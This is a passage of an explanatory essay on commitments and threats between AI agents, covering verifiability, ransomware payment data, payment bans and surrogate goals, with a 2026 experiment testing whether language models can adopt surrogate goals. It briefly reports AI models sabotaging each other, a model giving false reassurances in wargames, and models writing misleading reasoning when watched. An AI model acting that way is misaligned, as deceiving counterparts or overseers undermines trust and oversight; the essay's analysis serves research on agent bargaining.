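In each cell, A's payoff comes first. The game has three stable outcomes. In two of them, one side commits and the other yields. In the third, each side commits at random. Suppose B commits with probability *q*. A's expected payoff is −*q* if it does not commit and (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*, if it does. The two are equal when *q* is 10%, and the same calculation applies to B. Both sides then commit in 1% of encounters, and each side loses an average of 0.1 per encounter. With 10,000 encounters a day, there would be 100 crashes a day.

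Now suppose B always sees whether A has committed before choosing. If A has committed, B yields, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. A knows this and always commits. The crash rate falls from 1% to zero, but B now loses 1 every time.

Imperfect visibility can be worse than no visibility. The table extends the calculation to cases where B sees A's commitment only some of the time and A knows how often. The first three rows show the outcome in which both sides choose at random.

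| Chance that B sees A's commitment in time | A commits | B commits after seeing nothing | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 22% | 2% |
| 80% | 36% | 83% | 6% |
| 100% | Always | Does not arise | Never |

An unreliable way of inspecting commitments can increase the danger of a crash. When B is likely to see A's commitment and yield, committing is safer for A, so A commits more often. B also commits more often when it sees nothing, because it takes this as a sign that A is uncommitted. If B has missed a commitment that A made and commits too, they crash. The agents might instead settle into a pattern where B always yields, so they may not commit this often.

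Clifton points out that transparency can either hinder binding commitments or encourage them. A country that watches another closely may discover a doomsday device before it is ready, but a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Being able to see the other side's commitments is then a disadvantage, which gives the watching side a reason to commit earlier. Two AI agents could each bind themselves before meeting any rival. Neither would then see the other's commitment in time, however transparent they both were when they met.

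Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent binds itself to carry out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split of the prize. If both agents choose the same split, and it gives each more than it expects from the race, they settle and neither carries out its threat. But the agents might calculate fairness differently. If Bob's agent insists on half and the rival's on 60%, both are still bound to carry out their threats. Clifton therefore also suggests committing to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, that can handle small disagreements.

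### What today's agents can verify

Current AI agents are a long way from the programs in these models. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that existing systems lacked the abilities their model assumed. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) still lists the need to reveal strategies or source code as a practical obstacle, and adds that different agents may have incompatible ways of making commitments.

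Seeing a language model's code would reveal little about what it will do in a new dispute, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers and nobody can reliably predict it from them. Two agents that run the same model are also not running the same program in Tennenholtz's sense if their instructions differ. For example, the Claude agents that sabotaged each other over a shared codebase were copies of one model with conflicting instructions.

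An agent's reasoning might be easier to read. In Payne's wargames, an opponent that had read Claude's private reasoning would have known when its reassuring signals were false. But a model that expected its opponent to read its reasoning could write different reasoning.

In a February 2026 review of how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest judged that the technology for verifying claims about AI systems was at an early stage. A rival would have to confirm that the known systems would not help to attack it and that no secret ones existed. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so an inspection may soon be out of date. Hardware that could enforce limits on a model may take several years to develop.

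Agents can verify simple software outside the model more easily than the model itself. The rival could give a trusted marketplace a short script that publishes the advertisements on Friday if Bob's shop is still listed. Bob's agent could read the script and confirm that the rival has no way to cancel it, without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Clifton notes that what a program outputs can differ from what happens in the world, but here the marketplace controls both.

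Such scripts are better suited to threats than to assurances. To make its threat credible, the rival only has to show that one harmful act will follow from one easily checked event, whereas to reassure Bob it has to show that no agent it controls, now or later, will harm him in any way or make another demand. Unless operators restrict what agents can bind themselves to do, agents will probably be able to make verifiable threats before they can make verifiable promises of restraint.

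## Refusing threats and redirecting them

If rivals can make threats that Bob's agent can verify, Bob should decide in advance how the agent will respond. He could tell it never to give in, so that nobody gains by threatening it. Or he could give it a surrogate goal, so that rivals threaten something he doesn't mind losing. Ransomware is a useful test of refusal because the attackers are numerous, often anonymous and always meeting new targets, and the same may be true of AI agents.

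### The argument for always refusing

1. A threatener makes a threat because the target might comply.
2. This target has a fixed policy of refusing, and the threatener knows about it.
3. The threatener believes that the target will keep to the policy even when refusing hurts more than giving in.
4. The threatener can tell this target apart from others that might comply.
5. Carrying out the threat gains the threatener nothing in itself.
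6. The threatener therefore expects only a loss from threatening this target, and leaves it alone.

A threatener's ability to tell which targets will refuse matters most when it deals with many strangers. In the threat game, a rival that always follows through breaks even if 29% of shop owners comply. Suppose half of them refuse and the rival can't tell which half. It gains 1.5 on average from each threat, so it threatens everyone. Owners who give in lose 5, and owners who refuse lose 10. Refusing protects nobody until about 71% of owners do it. If the rival lost only 0.1 instead of 2 when it followed through, about 98% would have to refuse to deter it. But if the rival could identify refusers, even a lone owner would gain by refusing.

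Kidnapping meets some of these conditions better than ransomware does. A kidnapper often knows a victim's nationality, and the American and British governments have long said they will not pay ransoms to terrorist groups. But a government's policy may not stop a family or an employer from paying, and refusal can lead to a death, so kidnappers have reason to doubt that they will be refused. Even the instructions that Oesterheld and colleagues gave their test agents describe paying a child's kidnapper as arguably rational.

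### How many ransomware victims pay

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some now do only that. Withholding a key takes no effort, so attackers lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat when a victim refuses, and they may stay in business even if few victims pay.

Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) covers cases handled by Coveware, a response firm that Veeam owns. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations, drawn from Dutch police files and a response firm's records. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Sophos, a security company, surveyed victims for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026).

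| Source | Victims | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam | Coveware's cases | 2019 | 77% |
| Veeam | Coveware's cases | 2025 | 24% |
| Veeam | Coveware's cases | April–June 2026 | 19% |
| Veeam | Coveware's cases of data theft only | April–June 2026 | 15% |
| Meurs and colleagues | Organisations in the Dutch records | 2019–2023 | 25% |
| Computing | Chainalysis estimate | 2024 | 64% |
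| Computing | Chainalysis estimate | 2025 | 29% |
| Sophos | Victims with encrypted data | 2026 survey | 48% |

None of these is a random sample of victims. Sophos's rate is higher partly because it leaves out attacks that encrypted nothing, and Sophos reports that the rate has stayed near 50% for four years. Payment rates have clearly fallen among Coveware's clients and in the Chainalysis estimates, but they may not have fallen for every kind of victim.

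### Whether refusal has reduced attacks

According to Computing, claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the payment rate fell by more than half. Attackers often publicise victims because they haven't paid, so the rise in claims doesn't necessarily count against the argument that refusal stops threats. If attackers claimed only the victims who didn't pay, a fall in the payment rate from 64% to 29% would nearly double claims without any increase in attacks.

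Attackers' income is a better guide to their incentives than the share of victims who pay. At the start of 2019, according to an earlier edition of the report by Veeam, 85% of victims paid and the average payment was $12,762, or about $10,800 per case. In late 2025, 20% paid and the average was $591,988, or about $118,000 per case. Attackers collected about eleven times as much per case, although far fewer victims paid. A few very large payments raise the recent average, and these figures leave out what attackers spend on breaking in.

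A group called CL0P made up for refusals by attacking more organisations. In 2023 it stole data from more than 100 organisations through one file-transfer product, and close to 20% paid. Months later it hit more than 2,000 through another product. About 2.5% paid, but that was roughly 50 victims, compared with about 20 in the earlier campaign. In 2024 it attacked several hundred more and nobody paid, but it later ran another campaign through Oracle's business software. Veeam expects groups that only steal data to return to encryption or find other ways to profit from break-ins.

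Police action may have affected the LockBit group more than refusal did. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the group's revenue fell by almost 80% after police seized its systems in 2024. LockBit nevertheless resumed its attacks.

These figures mostly reflect case-by-case refusals, not a fixed policy that attackers know about in advance. Many victims refuse because they can recover without paying. The University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* reports that organisations with recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay. Meurs and colleagues found that backups that only partly worked gave no such advantage. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), a game-theoretic analysis, argues that attackers will lose their incentive only if victims have much cheaper options than paying. For Bob, savings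 or a second sales channel might make a refusal more believable than any announcement would.

### What victims get for paying

Most attackers in the Dutch data kept their side of the bargain. Of the 119 victims who paid:

- 3 (2.5%) received no key
- 8 (6.7%) received a key that was late or did not fully work at first
- 9 (7.6%) faced demands for more money

Meurs and colleagues regard their figures for failures with keys as lower bounds, because victims don't report everything that happens afterwards. One company paid about €10,000, then learned that this was the price per server and that the full price was about €1.3 million. It refused, and recovery cost it at least €2.5 million. Another company received only one of three keys, but got the other two by pointing out that withholding them would damage the attackers' reputation.

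In a survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, 69% of organisations that paid a ransom said they had been attacked more than once. Without the same figure for organisations that refused, this doesn't show that paying attracts attacks. In the Dutch data, by contrast, no victim who paid was infected again within a year.

Promises to delete stolen data are much less reliable. A victim can test a decryption key but can't check whether someone has kept a copy of the data. When police seized LockBit's systems, they found that the group had not intentionally deleted any data since 2022, despite repeated payments. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the theft of customer records from the software company Klue in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group held samples and the victims' names,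 and the threats continued.

Distrust of such promises may explain more of the recent refusals than principle does. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the research firm Unit 221B advises victims not to negotiate with a group called SLSH, because the group makes promises it does not intend to keep. A target that refuses out of distrust might still pay a threatener it trusted, so other threateners can learn little from its refusals about their own chances.

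No similar count exists for victims who refuse. Attackers who encrypt files do much of the harm before they make a demand, so the rate at which they carry out threats would depend on whether researchers counted locked files, published data or both.

### Payment bans

A legal ban can make a policy of refusal public and hard to abandon. North Carolina's ban on ransomware payments covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions, according to StateScoop. A North Carolina official argues in The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* that the law removes a difficult decision and gives attackers less reason to target public bodies.

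A ban on ransom payments deters attackers only if they know which victims it covers. Many attackers break in wherever they find a stolen password, and may not learn who the victim is until later. In Government Technology's *Banning ransomware payments brings new challenges*, Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force, doubts that small, separate bans will do much, and says that a national ban on public and private payments would reach further. The Task Force could not agree on whether to recommend a ban. Attackers also have reason to expect money from public bodies, because 72% of the local and state government organisations in Sophos's survey paid, more than in any other sector.

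In January 2025 the British Home Office began consulting on a ban on ransomware payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (February 2026), a law firm's summary, describes a targeted ban as the most likely outcome, though the details were still unsettled.

The case for these bans still rests mainly on predictions. A better test would compare attacks on North Carolina's agencies before and after the law with attacks on similar agencies in states without one. Meurs and colleagues call a ban a "nuclear option" because an unprepared victim would have to rebuild from scratch. They prefer taxing ransoms or capping them by law, which would still let victims pay but strengthen their bargaining position.

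### How a surrogate goal works

A surrogate goal is meant to limit the harm when refusal doesn't prevent a threat. Clifton credits the idea to work by Tobias Baumann in 2017 and 2018. In Bob's case it works as follows:

1. The rival can threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising.
2. Bob makes his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the advertising.
3. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in.
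4. If the agent refuses and the rival follows through, the rival has lost $100 and Bob has lost nothing.

The table uses the payoffs of the threat game and assumes that the agent gives in 40% of the time.

| What happens | Rival, either threat | Bob, advertising threat | Bob, burning threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Agent refuses, rival follows through | −2 | −10 | 0 |
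| Average | +0.8 | −8 | −2 |

The rival is no worse off, because it has the same chance of success and loses the same amount if it fails. Game theorists call a change that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it a safe Pareto improvement. Bob also doesn't need to know how likely a threat was. If he paid the rival a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate that likelihood to avoid paying too much.

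The rival must believe that the agent treats both threats alike. Bob is tempted to cheat, because he would lose nothing if the agent ignored every threat to burn money. If the rival suspects this, it will go back to threatening the advertisements. The rival needs some proof of how the agent decides, which today's agents can rarely give.

Even if a rival believes that the agent has the surrogate goal, it has no reason to prefer the threat to burn money, because both threats work equally well. To give it one, Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertising threat. But if the rival failed to notice the surrogate goal, the agent would then refuse real threats more often than Bob would otherwise have wanted.

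The exchange is also unequal if the advertising brings the rival customers, since burning money would not bring it any. A stranger who could not have hurt Bob can still threaten to burn money, so the agent has to check that the threatener could have made a real threat. Ransomware is a poor fit because attackers usually encrypt the files before they make a demand.

### The 2026 experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario.

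They compared four methods:

- **Prompting** explains surrogate goals to the model and asks it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples in which it answers a burning threat as it would answer the ordinary one.
- **Three-step scaffolding** uses code to split the task into separate prompts. The model first detects a burning threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.
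- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation** is the same, except that the researchers trained the model to do the rewriting.

The separate prompts matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user may be less willing to give in.

The main measure was the squared difference between a model's chance of giving in to the burning threat and its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, three-step scaffolding came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The order of the top two is uncertain because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with scaffolding this model refused to translate so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results.

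A surrogate goal should not change what the agent does when nobody is making a threat. For example, Bob wouldn't want his agent to campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's chance of stopping the burning.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour |
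|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | 1 to 5 percentage points at most, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with step-by-step reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without step-by-step reasoning | More than 10 points |

Scaffolding also had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. Prompting did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's, mostly because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding overall because its errors are small and it has the fewest side effects.

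The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far more capable and might follow a simple prompt much better, but they might also find reasons not to honour a threat that can't hurt their user. In early trials some models seemed never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write detailed instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour, so the results describe models given those instructions.

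No agent played the threatener, so the experiment shows that a target can treat two threats almost alike, but not that threateners would believe this or switch to burning money. Limiting the choice to two options also made the task easier. With more options, Bob's agent might answer an advertising campaign with its own advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

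### Choosing between refusal and redirection

Refusing threats reduces the incentive to make them, but Bob suffers the full harm whenever a rival carries one out anyway. Redirecting threats removes most of that harm but leaves the incentive unchanged. In the example above, Bob loses an average of 2 from each redirected threat and 10 from each refused threat that a rival carries out. Refusal is therefore better for him only if it prevents more than 80% of the threats he would otherwise receive. A well-known company with a public record of refusing might prevent that many, but a small shop that receives automated threats from strangers probably would not.

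The rival would also react differently to the two policies. Refusal takes away the 0.8 units it expected to gain, so it has a reason to commit itself before Bob does or to act as if it didn't know his policy. Redirection leaves that gain intact, so the rival has no reason to resist it, but targets who give in are no better off. Extortion could therefore still be profitable in a marketplace full of agents with surrogate goals.

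Bob could combine refusal and redirection by having his agent refuse every threat of real harm but respond as usual to threats to burn money. A rival that understood and believed this would always choose to burn money, and would do as well as before. A rival that had not heard of the arrangement, or did not believe it, would still run the advertisements.
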